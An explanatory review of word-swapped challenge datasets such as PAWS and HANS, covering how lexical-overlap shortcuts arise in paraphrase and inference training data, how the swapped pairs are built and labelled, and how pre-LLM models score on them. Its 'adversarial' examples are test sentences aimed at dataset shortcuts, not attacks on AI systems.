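# Word-swapped adversarial datasets: how they expose lexical-overlap shortcuts, and whether training on them improves generalisation

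## The word-overlap shortcut and the data that teach it

Word-swapped adversarial datasets are collections of sentence pairs in which both sentences use the same or nearly the same words, arranged differently. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" share every word but differ in meaning. Natural language processing researchers use these pairs to test whether a model that compares sentences takes account of word order or relies mostly on shared words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built the best-known collection for paraphrase, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built its counterpart for inference, HANS. Both teams also added such pairs to training data, which raises the question of whether a model trained this way learns that word order matters in general or only how to handle similar pairs.

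### The two tasks

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labelled as duplicate or not. Joshua New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives an example of a duplicate pair, "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question that begins "If I had to choose between learning Java and Python". The questions differ in wording and structure, but the same answer would serve both.

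Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not entail the hypothesis even though it still contains every word of the hypothesis. The two standard training sets are SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and MNLI (also called MultiNLI), which draws on ten genres, including fiction and letters.

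### Measuring shared words

A bag of words represents a sentence only by which words it contains and how often, without their order. Lexical overlap is the extent to which two sentences share the same words, and Zhang and colleagues measure it as the cosine between two word-count vectors. Each sentence becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, and the cosine is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

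where a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries.

Both flight sentences contain "flights", "from", "New", "York", "to" and "Florida" once each. The product a · b is therefore 6, each vector has length √6, and the cosine is 6/6 = 1.0, the highest possible value. Zhang and colleagues also give a third sentence, "Flights to Florida from NYC", which means the same as the first. It has five words and shares four of them with the first sentence, so its cosine is 4/(√6 × √5), or about 0.73. The true paraphrase therefore scores lower than the sentence that reverses the route.

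NLI researchers often measure word overlap in one direction only. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) define overlap as the percentage of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. This suits the task because a premise may contain much that the hypothesis leaves out.

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but differs from the rule the task should teach. The overlap heuristic is the shortcut of answering "paraphrase" or "entailment" whenever the words match. An ordinary test set detects shortcuts poorly because it comes from the same source as the training set, so the same rule succeeds on both. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, which are test sets on which a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers. In this literature, "adversarial" means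 that somebody chose the examples to defeat a shortcut. It need not involve an attacker or a search for one particular model's weak points.

### Counts in the training data

The first kind of evidence for the overlap heuristic is a count of how often it would be right, which requires no model.

Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 pairs in QQP with identical bags of words, and 80% of them are paraphrases. In QQP as a whole, O'Reilly's *TensorFlow Deep Learning Projects* counts 149,306 duplicates among 404,351 pairs, or about 37%. A pair with identical bags of words is therefore about twice as likely to be labelled a paraphrase as a pair picked at random. Some of these pairs are reorderings that could hardly change the meaning, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", which Tu and colleagues cite. Training on many pairs like this encourages a model to ignore word order.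 In a training set of 364,000 pairs, Tu and colleagues found 247, or about 0.07%, that have the same words but different meanings.

McCoy and colleagues made the corresponding count for MNLI, using examples in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Of these, 2,158 are labelled entailment, as the overlap heuristic predicts, and 261 are not. The imbalance is greater for narrower versions of the rule. When the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, 1,274 examples support the heuristic and 72 contradict it. When it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause, the figures are 1,004 and 58.

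About half of the 261 counterexamples give a model little reason to abandon the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second crude rule, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction, and still ignore word order everywhere else. Of the other 128, a few are close to the pairs that researchers later built on purpose. For example, one MNLI premise reads "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", and its hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". In others, the hypothesis cuts a sentence short and changes its meaning. One premise says that Enron executives were free to exercise their stock options, while the hypothesis says only that they were free to exercise.

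The MNLI training set has 392,702 examples, so the 261 non-entailment examples whose words all match make up 0.066% of it. A model that got only these wrong would still have 99.93% accuracy on its training data. However, training minimises a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over all examples. If neutral and contradiction are treated as one label, "not entailment", a model that can tell when all the words match but knows nothing of their order minimises its loss by giving entailment a probability of 2,158/2,419, or 0.89, whenever they match. Its average loss on the matching examples is then about 0.34, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss between the two labels. Averaged over the whole training set, this adds only about 0.002 to the loss. Learning to use word order perfectly on these examples could therefore reduce the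 overall loss by at most that amount, so training only weakly favours learning it.

Tu and colleagues report 727 MNLI examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment, nearly three times as many as McCoy and colleagues found. Differences in how the two groups handled punctuation, capitals or repeated words might explain the gap. The gap matters little here, because even 727 examples are less than 0.2% of the training set.

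### Where the pattern comes from

QQP and the NLI sets have the same imbalance for different reasons, and in QQP the cause is sampling. According to Quora's release note, which the data site Baselight reproduces, the company's first sample contained far too many duplicates, so it added negative examples, some of them pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. Related questions share a topic word or two, but seldom all their words. Quora warned that the resulting dataset does not represent the questions people ask on the site.

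The artifacts in SNLI and MNLI come from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Each worker saw a premise and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one definitely not true. Workers wanted to finish quickly and fell into habits. For the true sentence, they dropped details or replaced a specific word with a general one. They often added a purpose or cause to write the possible sentence, and a negation or an incompatible activity to write the false one. The SNLI guidelines may have prompted some of this, since their sample premise, "Two dogs are running through a field", came with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors" and the contradiction "The pets are sitting on a couch".

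Deleting words produces an entailed hypothesis with complete overlap, whereas adding a purpose or changing the activity brings in new words. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradicting ones, and they report a similar trend in MNLI. The three labels are about equally common, so roughly 96% of fully contained hypotheses are entailed. Workers could also write a false sentence by swapping the premise's subject and object, but evidently few think of this when they can add "not". McCoy and colleagues conjecture that any NLI dataset collected in this way will have the same gap, because MNLI has it despite its variety of genres.

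*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) points out that low overlap also correlates with the non-entailment label, a correlation that earlier work on NLI had neglected. A model can therefore use the degree of overlap as a cue, not just the rare cases of a complete match.

Gururangan and colleagues stress that none of this makes any single example wrong. The problem is the proportions of different kinds of examples in the data. Some correlation between word overlap and entailment is probably unavoidable, since a sentence that follows from another tends to mention the same things.

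A recent dataset gives an idea of how stubborn the cue is. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, built an NLI test of knowledge about Southeast Asian cultures. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, write the sentences, and native speakers then checked them. The prompt expressly forbade high word overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis. The team then tried a baseline that looks at nothing but overlap, measured as shared words divided by all distinct words in the pair: it answers entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle and neutral for the lowest. On the unfiltered pairs this rule reached a weighted F1 score of 56.95%. (F1 combines how many of a model's answers for a label are right with how many cases of that label it finds; random guessing among three equally common labels gives about 33%.)

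To remove such cues, Chomphooyod and colleagues rejected pairs that either a simple bag-of-words classifier or an existing NLI model could label correctly, and had GPT-5.2 rewrite them. The overlap rule still scored 54.09% on the "normal" part of the dataset, which contains the pairs that passed at the first attempt, but only 39.66% on the "hard" part, which contains the rewritten pairs. After filtering, mean overlap was still highest for entailment (0.41), followed by contradiction (0.34) and neutral (0.30), though the gaps between labels had shrunk.

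The drop on the hard part is real progress, though slightly less than it appears. The hard part has a surplus of entailment labels, which makes its scores hard to compare with those on the normal part. A rule based on hypothesis length did better on the hard part (54.04%) than on the normal part (39.02%), which the team attributes to the same imbalance. Gururangan and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2018, that removing the examples that give away one cue may leave a set that contains a new one.

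### From incentive to behaviour

Given these counts, a model that relied on word overlap would do well on the standard data and lose very little accuracy on the exceptions. Only a model's answers on suitable test pairs can show whether it does rely on overlap. Even a few hundred counterexamples can still be useful in training. When Tu and colleagues removed the high-overlap, non-entailed examples from MNLI, pretrained models did markedly worse on HANS, so those models had been learning something from the examples.

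What a model makes of rare examples depends on its design as well as on the data. For a strictly order-blind model there is nothing to learn, since two sentences with the same bag of words are the same input. The experiments on swapped pairs cover a wide range of designs:

| Type | Model | How it handles a sentence pair |
|---|---|---|
| Order-blind | Bag-of-words encoder (BOW) | Condenses each sentence into one vector built from its words and compares the two. The version in Zhang and colleagues also encodes pairs of adjacent words, so a little order gets in. |
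| Order-blind | Decomposable Attention (DA or DecAtt) | Aligns the words of one sentence with those of the other and adds up the comparisons, with no information about position. |
| Recurrent | BiLSTM | Reads each sentence word by word in both directions, so that the code for a word reflects its context. |
| Recurrent | ESIM | Encodes both sentences with a BiLSTM and adds further layers that compare them. |
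| Tree-based | SPINN | Combines words into phrases, and phrases into a sentence, along a grammatical parse tree. |
| Interaction-based | DIIN | Compares short word sequences across the two sentences in a grid and looks for patterns in it with a convolutional network, a design familiar from image recognition. |
| Pre-trained Transformer | BERT | Relates every word to every other through a mechanism called attention. It learns first from over three billion words of text, and then from the labelled pairs of the task (fine-tuning). |
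| Large language model | GPT, Llama, Qwen and others | Generates text after training on far larger collections, and can label a pair in reply to a written instruction, without fine-tuning on the task. |

For all but the last of these, the model learns the task from labelled examples in QQP or MNLI, so the counts directly describe what training rewards. They are a much weaker guide to the behaviour of a large language model that answers from an instruction alone.

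## How word-swapped pairs are built

Standard datasets contain only a few hundred pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, so researchers who need thousands have to make them. Swapping two words is easy, but it is harder to produce a natural sentence and to know whether its meaning has changed. The datasets of 2018 and 2019 address these problems with methods ranging from fixed sentence templates to several hundred thousand human judgments.

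### Swapping words in PAWS

Zhang and colleagues built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) from real sentences in QQP and Wikipedia. A program rearranges the words in each sentence. For example, it could turn "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York". A language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, then filters out unreadable results.

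The program first tags the sentence. One tool marks each word as a noun, a preposition and so on, and another looks for names of people, places and organisations. Where the name finder is more than 95% certain, its tag replaces the part of speech. "New York" and "Florida" each become a LOCATION, and the sentence turns into a template: noun, preposition, LOCATION, preposition, LOCATION. (This assumes that the tagger treats "from" and "to" alike.)

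Next, the program sorts the sentence's own words and phrases by tag, which here gives one noun, two prepositions and two locations. It then refills the template from left to right, using each item once. Five items can stand in 120 different orders, but only four of them fit the template:

- flights from New York to Florida
- flights from Florida to New York
- flights to New York from Florida
- flights to Florida from New York

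A long sentence can have too many possible fillings to try them all, so the program uses beam search. After filling each slot, it scores the partial sentences with a language model trained on a billion words and keeps only the best 100. Because every item is used exactly once, the finished sentence contains the same words as the original, so the cosine similarity between their bag-of-words vectors is 1.0.

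Finally, the program takes the best-scoring sentence that differs from the original. If s is the original and s′ the new sentence, it keeps the pair when

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0

where LM is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to the sentence. If these are natural logarithms, the new sentence may be at most e³, or about 20, times less probable than the original. Zhang and colleagues set this threshold by hand, as a compromise between the quality of the sentences and their number. "Flights from Florida to New York" is about as ordinary as the original and should pass easily.

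None of these steps checks whether the swap changes the meaning. Two of the three new flight sentences reverse the route, but "flights to Florida from New York" is a paraphrase of the original. The program would choose that paraphrase if the language model scored it highest, so people have to label each pair.

In both sources, only about 3% of candidate sentences had a valid swap that also scored high enough. This left 16,280 pairs from Quora and 50,000 from Wikipedia.

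### Back translation and the inversion rate

In a preliminary test, swapping produced about four non-paraphrases for every paraphrase. A model trained only on swapped pairs could learn the opposite shortcut, answering "not a paraphrase" whenever the words match. Zhang and colleagues therefore added paraphrases with equally high overlap, which they generated by back translation (translating a sentence into another language and back).

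For each English sentence, a translation system produced its five best German versions, and a second system translated each of these back into English in five ways. This gave up to 25 new sentences, many of them duplicates. The team chose German because it led to more reordering than other languages while still giving good translations.

PAWS includes only back translations whose word-count cosine with the original is at least 0.9. One example replaces "formed" with "founded" in "Erikson formed the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians". The two sentences have ten words each and share nine, so their cosine is 0.9, just enough to qualify. "Flights to Florida from NYC", with its cosine of 0.73, would be excluded. The paraphrases in PAWS therefore stay close to their originals, so the dataset hardly tests whether a model can recognise a paraphrase that uses very different words.

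The other filter is the inversion rate, which measures how much the word order has changed. To compute it, the program links each word in one sentence to the same word in the other. If a word occurs several times, the first occurrence is linked to the first, the second to the second, and any left over are skipped. Two links cross when their words appear in opposite orders in the two sentences. The inversion rate is the number of crossing pairs of links divided by the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n links. In Zhang and colleagues' example, six links form 15 pairs and 9 of them cross, so the rate is 9/15 = 0.6.

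The flight sentences also have six links:

| | flights | from | New | York | to | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in "flights from New York to Florida" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Position in "flights from Florida to New York" | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

"New" and "York" each cross both "to" and "Florida", which makes four crossings. "To" also crosses "Florida", bringing the total to five. The rate is 5/15, or 0.33.

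Two sentences can have a high rate and still mean the same thing. In PAWS, for example, one back translation turns "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" into "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". The eight links form 28 pairs, 11 of which cross, so the rate is 0.39, higher than for the reversed flight route.

Zhang and colleagues used the rate only to make sure that the back translations included some reordering. They sampled the results so that at least half of the pairs had a rate above 0.02. This threshold is low, since a single crossing is enough to exceed it in a pair with up to ten links. The other pairs need no reordering, and the Erikson pair, for example, has a rate of 0.

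### Human judgments and recombined pairs

Annotators first accepted, corrected or rejected each swapped sentence without seeing its source. Most corrections were small, such as changing "a apple" to "an apple". Back translations skipped this stage because the translation system's output was already fluent. Five annotators then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The team kept a swapped pair only if at least four annotators agreed.

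| | Quora swaps | Wikipedia swaps | Wikipedia back translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs sent to annotators | 16,280 | 50,000 | 26,897 |
| Left after correction | 14,325 (88.0%) | 47,290 (94.6%) | no correction stage |
| Paraphrases | 4,693 (33%) | 5,725 (12%) | 25,521 (94.9%) |
| Non-paraphrases | 9,632 (67%) | 41,565 (88%) | 1,376 (5.1%) |
| Agreement of single votes with the majority | 92.0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
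| Left when four of five had to agree | 12,665 | 43,647 | not given |

For the swapped pairs that remained, agreement rose to 95.8% for Quora and 97.5% for Wikipedia. Each judgment took about 24 seconds, so five judgments for each of the 88,512 pairs across all three columns would take nearly 3,000 hours.

During the correction stage, some annotators, who could not see the source sentence, repaired a swapped sentence by turning it back into the source, which produced a pair of identical sentences. Zhang and colleagues removed such pairs from the development and test sets but kept them in the training data, where they make up about 8%. A model trained without these pairs would give identical sentences a low similarity score.

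The last step combines pairs that already have labels. Suppose that s₁ is an original sentence, s₂ its swapped version and s₁′ a back translation of s₁. The program can then label the new pair (s₂, s₁′) without asking anyone:

- If s₂ and s₁′ both mean the same as s₁, they mean the same as each other, and the new pair is a paraphrase.
- If exactly one of them means the same as s₁, the new pair is a non-paraphrase.
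- If neither does, the label is unknown, and the program leaves the pair out.

The last rule is necessary because two sentences can both differ in meaning from the original and still be paraphrases of each other, as with "flights from Florida to New York" and "flights to New York from Florida". The program applies the same rules to back translations of the swapped sentence.

Recombination balances the labels and also makes a new shortcut less useful. Swapped Wikipedia pairs have the same words, apart from corrections, and are mostly non-paraphrases, whereas back translations often replace a word and are mostly paraphrases. In a set with only these two kinds of pair, a model could do well by answering "paraphrase" whenever the words differ slightly. Recombination adds non-paraphrases whose words also differ slightly.

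PAWS has 108,463 labelled pairs in three parts:

| Part | Training | Development | Test | Share of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-QQP | 11,988 | 677 | none | 31.3% |
| PAWS-Wiki | 49,401 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 44.2% |
| PAWS-Wiki-Swap | 30,397 | none | none | 9.6% |

PAWS-QQP contains only swapped pairs. The team used back translation only for Wikipedia, because Quora's labels were already less imbalanced and the translation systems handled its questions badly. PAWS-Wiki-Swap contains the Wikipedia swaps whose source sentence had no usable back translation. It is the least balanced part and is used only as extra training data.

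Another, much larger set contains 656,000 pairs without human labels. Its labels come from assuming that every swap is a non-paraphrase and every back translation is a paraphrase, then applying the recombination rules. Going by the human judgments on Wikipedia, about 12% of its swaps and 5% of its back translations would be mislabelled.

### Translating PAWS into other languages

*PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extended PAWS to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean by translating its examples. Repeating the swapping procedure in each language would have required good taggers and name finders for all six. Translation also gives every language the same examples, so researchers can compare results across languages or pair a German sentence with a Japanese one.

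For each language, professional translators who were native speakers translated 4,000 pairs from the PAWS-Wiki development set. They saw each sentence on its own so that its partner could not influence the translation, and a second person checked a random sample. The translators left out about 1.4% of the pairs, mostly because the English was incomplete or ambiguous, as in "It said that Easipower was". This left 23,659 pairs across all languages, roughly half for development and half for testing. The 49,401 training pairs were machine-translated. All translated pairs kept the labels of the English originals.

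Translating the sentences separately can reduce the overlap that PAWS depends on. In one German pair, the name "Slovak" is unchanged in one sentence but becomes "Slowake" in the other. In a Chinese pair, the names of three councils are in English in one sentence and Chinese in the other, so a model has to recognise that they refer to the same organisations.

PAWS-X also revealed some mistakes in PAWS. Yang and colleagues' best model got 32 test examples wrong in all seven languages, and some of these had wrong labels or garbled sentences. In one pair, Thomas Wright Hill marries Sarah Lea in one sentence, and Sarah marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the other. The swap moved the bride's surname to the groom's name, but PAWS labels the pair a paraphrase. *KurdSTS* (2025) describes another adaptation of PAWS, into Central Kurdish.

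### Sentences from templates

McCoy and colleagues built their dataset, HANS, from templates rather than natural sentences. It tests the overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it, one for unbroken stretches of the premise and one for its complete grammatical units. For each of the three, they wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each of the 30 templates with 1,000 combinations of words, producing 30,000 examples.

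The five templates in which word overlap misleads, and the hypothesis is not simply a stretch of the premise, are the closest to PAWS:

| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. |
| Passive | The senators were recommended by the managers. | The senators recommended the managers. |
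| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. |
| Relative clause | The actors advised the manager who the tourists saw. | The manager advised the tourists. |
| Conjunction | The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents advised the tourists. |

In HANS, only the subject-object template swaps words without dropping any. The others drop some words, and the templates for the narrower heuristics do not reorder anything. For example, "The lawyer by the actor ran" does not entail "The actor ran", even though the premise ends with those words in that order. HANS therefore tests sentence structure more broadly than PAWS, but it contains fewer true word swaps than its size suggests.

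McCoy and colleagues controlled the vocabulary in two ways. Every noun had to be a plausible subject or object for the verbs it appears with, which rules out pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where common sense alone is enough to find the answer. Each verb also had to occur at least 50 times in MNLI in every grammatical pattern that a template uses it in. Otherwise, a model might misread "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" because it had only seen "believed" with a noun as its object, as in "I believed the man".

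HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in swapped pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, so the swapped sentence, "The actor helped the judge", is strictly neutral. But many readers would take the first sentence to imply that the help went only one way, which would make the swapped sentence a contradiction.

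HANS can be hard for people even though its sentences are short. Three linguists who did not know the dataset answered 97% of their examples correctly, but 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%. An earlier study found 92% human accuracy on MNLI. The 95 crowdworkers had all passed ten simple control questions, while another 105 failed at least one. Some templates produce sentences that are easy to misread, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", which has no comma after "presented". The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed examples (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they were probably not relying on word overlap.

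Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, used a single construction, the comparison. Every premise has the form "X is more Y than Z", and three rules supply the hypotheses:

| Type | Entailed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Same | X is more Y than Z | Z is more Y than X |
| More-less | Z is less Y than X | X is less Y than Z |
| Not | Z is not more Y than X | X is not more Y than Z |

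Within each type, the two hypotheses contain the same words, so an order-blind model cannot distinguish them and gets at most half of them right. The labels follow from logic, since two people cannot each be more cheerful than the other. This avoids the doubt about whether sentences like the one about the judge and the actor are contradictory or neutral. Each type has 14,670 pairs, and the team kept the word frequencies close to those of SNLI, except for words the construction needs, such as "than". The sentences can be strange, such as one McCoy and colleagues cite that compares the nastiness of a "famous and arrogant cat" with that of a dog in glasses and a white dress.

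Templates are still in use. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a small set inspired by HANS in which entailed and non-entailed hypotheses share the same number of words with the premise. The wrong noun comes directly before the verb, so it looks like the subject.

### Changing who does what in existing sentences

A method between free rearrangement and templates is to parse a natural sentence and change one thing in it. In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) used a parser to find SNLI premises with a subject, verb and object, then swapped the subject and object to make each hypothesis. This gave 971 pairs, which they labelled as contradictions.

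They also built 1,783 pairs by adding an adjective. The program looks for a premise with two nouns and an adjective that SNLI uses elsewhere for both of them. It adds the adjective to one noun in the premise and to the other in the hypothesis. For example, the premise might mention an old man with a dog, and the hypothesis a man with an old dog. The intended label is neutral, because the premise does not give the dog's age. People who checked 100 pairs of each kind chose the intended label for 84% of the subject-object swaps and 88% of the adjective pairs. For another 14% of the swaps, they chose neutral instead of contradiction, two labels that McCoy and colleagues found hard to separate.

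In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) changed only the hypothesis. They used semantic role labelling, which identifies who does what to whom. In the hypothesis "A woman is using a large umbrella", it marks "using" as the main verb, the woman as the one who acts and the umbrella as the thing acted on. Swapping the two noun phrases and making the verb passive gives "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", which keeps the original label.

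A model trained on passives alone would learn that word order makes no difference. So when the original hypothesis was entailed, the program also made a "passive reversal" with the roles exchanged, "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", and labelled it a contradiction. Kim and colleagues obtained 129,832 passives and 39,482 reversals from SNLI's training data.

A smaller set of "person reversals" comes from FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against Wikipedia. If a claim that the evidence supports names a person on each side of the verb, a program swaps the names. "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" becomes the false claim that Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's. Few claims meet all the conditions, so a FEVER-based training set of 602,240 examples yielded only 3,154 reversals. In another set, invented birth and death dates are inserted after people's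 names, and the hypotheses are about those dates. In half of the contradictions, the hypothesis swaps the two dates.

### When a swap goes wrong

Some swaps leave the meaning unchanged. If Anna met Ben, then Ben met Anna, so a rule that labels every subject-object swap a contradiction would mislabel this pair. Kim and colleagues filtered out such reciprocal verbs, including "meet" and "kiss", as well as verbs followed by "with". PAWS leaves these cases to annotators, who do not always agree. Three of five annotators said that a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music changes meaning when the centuries are swapped. Strictly, the two questions ask about the same difference, because "different from" is symmetric.

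Lists cause the same problem on a larger scale. In an early version of PAWS, many swaps only turned "A and B" into "B and A", and Zhang and colleagues wrote rules that removed 99% of these. Without such rules or human judgments, swaps that preserve the meaning stay in the data with the wrong label. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a program to swap words of the same part of speech in image captions, and acknowledges that the new caption may still fit the image.

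Other swaps do change the meaning, but the result is so absurd that a reader can reject it without the original sentence. Kim and colleagues mention a man "being worn by a hat". To see how much this matters, they trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. Inference depends on the relation between the two, so such a classifier should do poorly. If it does well, the hypotheses contain clues to the answer.

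After training on SNLI with the added passives and reversals, the classifier labelled 95.98% of the passive reversals correctly, compared with 67.89% of the original examples and 64.69% of the ordinary passives. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on passive reversals by learning to recognise nonsense, without comparing the word order of the two sentences. The same kind of classifier labelled only 15.94% of the person reversals correctly, and Kim and colleagues concluded that person reversals are much more plausible than passive ones.

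They are probably right, since most names fit equally well on either side of a verb, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. In the FEVER training data, 92% of the examples are neutral and only 2% are contradictions. A classifier trained on this data without the premises is likely to predict "neutral", which is always wrong on a set made up entirely of contradictions. The test set also has only 69 person reversals, so 15.94% means 11 correct answers. The result for passive reversals is therefore strong evidence of a flaw, while the result for person reversals is weaker evidence that the flaw is absent.

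### Comparing the methods

| Dataset | Naturalness | Where the label comes from | Control over what changes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | Real sentences, with a language-model filter and human corrections | Human judgments, some combined by rule | Low | 108,463 |
| PAWS-X | Professional translations of PAWS | The English original | Low | 23,659, plus machine-translated training data |
| HANS | Plausible but stilted | The template | High, one construction at a time | 30,000 |
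| Comparisons of Dasgupta and colleagues | Often odd | Logic | High, but only one construction | 44,010 |
| Swaps and adjective pairs of Nie and colleagues | Altered captions | A rule, which people confirmed for 84% and 88% of a sample | High, two constructions | 971 and 1,783 |
| Passive reversals of Kim and colleagues | Often absurd | A rule, after filtering | High | 40,928 |
| Person reversals of Kim and colleagues | Mostly plausible | A rule, after filtering | High | 3,318 |

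Templates can produce an unlimited number of correctly labelled examples, and because HANS is built from them, a model's failures can be traced to specific constructions. But 1,000 sentences from one template differ only in their nouns and verbs, so a model trained on them may learn the template instead of the principle. PAWS sentences are far more varied, and people read and labelled them. However, its makers have little control over which constructions appear, and labelling each new batch takes many hours of work.

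Researchers can also control overlap without swapping words. *MahaParaphrase* (2025) sorts Marathi paraphrases and non-paraphrases, all checked by native speakers, into five groups each by word overlap. Testing a model on the non-paraphrases with at least 80% overlap would show whether it relies on word overlap. However, many of these pairs may differ by a replaced word, and a model can classify such pairs correctly without using word order.

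### Pairs written by language models

Large language models can write fluent sentences cheaply and follow instructions about what to change, so they would seem to remove much of the trade-off. Several datasets from 2024 to 2026 use them or related text generators, but few are designed to contain the same kind of pair as PAWS.

*Sentence Smith* (2025) uses a method close to word swapping. The system converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, in which points stand for things and events, and links stand for roles such as "the one who acts". To swap roles, it exchanges two randomly chosen points, such as a snake and a tiger, and a text generator then writes the new graph as a sentence. Because the swap is made in the graph rather than the text, the generator can adjust the grammar to fit, but the new sentence may not use exactly the same words as the original.

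More often, the model replaces words. In *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B wrote up to five "hard negatives" for each sentence, which should look similar to it but mean something else. But some of the published examples keep the original meaning. "You got the archaeologist and the psychologist wrong" became "You did not get the archaeologist and the psychologist right", and "Tonight will be long" became "Tonight will not be short". Training on such pairs teaches a model to treat sentences with the same meaning as different.

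Keeping the words constant is also difficult. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) includes a prompt for generating two sentences with the same words except for an added negation. But in the prompt's own example, an artist is adored "for her captivating performances" in one sentence and not adored "due to her underwhelming performances" in the other. A model that copies this pattern will produce pairs that differ in more than the negation.

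*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) creates NLI examples by giving a language model a premise and the desired label and prompting it to write a matching hypothesis. The label is correct only if the model followed the instruction. With a template, by contrast, the label follows from how the sentence is built, and in PAWS five people voted on each label.

Generated text can also introduce new shortcuts. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes this problem in search systems that learn to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. If a language model writes the irrelevant passages from a simple prompt, they contain factual errors and traces of the model's style, and the search system can learn to spot these instead of judging relevance. Swapped pairs would face the same risk if people wrote the originals and a model wrote only the non-paraphrases. PAWS reduces this risk by putting the original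 and generated sentences in random order and including generated sentences under both labels.

Researchers have used language models to build much larger collections of ordinary paraphrases. For *ParaFusion*, Jayawardena and Yapa (2024) had GPT-3.5 write five paraphrases for each of about 700,000 sentences, some from PAWS-Wiki, and ended up with around 2 million pairs. They asked for different words and sentence structure, and every pair is meant to be a paraphrase. Such data might help a model recognise paraphrases with little overlap, but they contain no high-overlap non-paraphrases to contradict the overlap heuristic.

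Human checking is still the slow part. For *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), GPT-3.5 wrote paraphrases meant to contain a particular type of change, such as a new word order. Fifteen people then answered questions about each pair and marked the words that had changed. The dataset has 500 pairs.

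## How models trained on standard data judge swapped pairs

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses word order is to train it on standard data alone and then test it on swapped pairs. Between 2018 and 2022, several teams did this with the kinds of model that preceded large language models. Most of these models did well on ordinary test sets but far worse than chance on pairs whose words match but whose meanings differ. Scores varied widely between models, and even between training runs of the same model.

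### Paraphrases in PAWS

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP and tested them on the 677 development pairs in the Quora part of PAWS:

| Model | Accuracy on QQP (%) | Accuracy on PAWS (%) | Area under the precision-recall curve on PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOW | 83.2 | 29.0 | 27.1 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 26.9 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 |
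| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 35.1 |

All six models scored below the 50% or so expected from coin tosses because most PAWS pairs from Quora are non-paraphrases, and the models labelled nearly all of them as paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of pairs in the whole Quora part are paraphrases, but they don't give the share for the 677 test pairs. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) report a model that correctly labelled 93.7% of the paraphrases, 42.0% of the non-paraphrases and 56.6% of all pairs. If they used the same 677 pairs, these figures imply that about 28% of the pairs are paraphrases.

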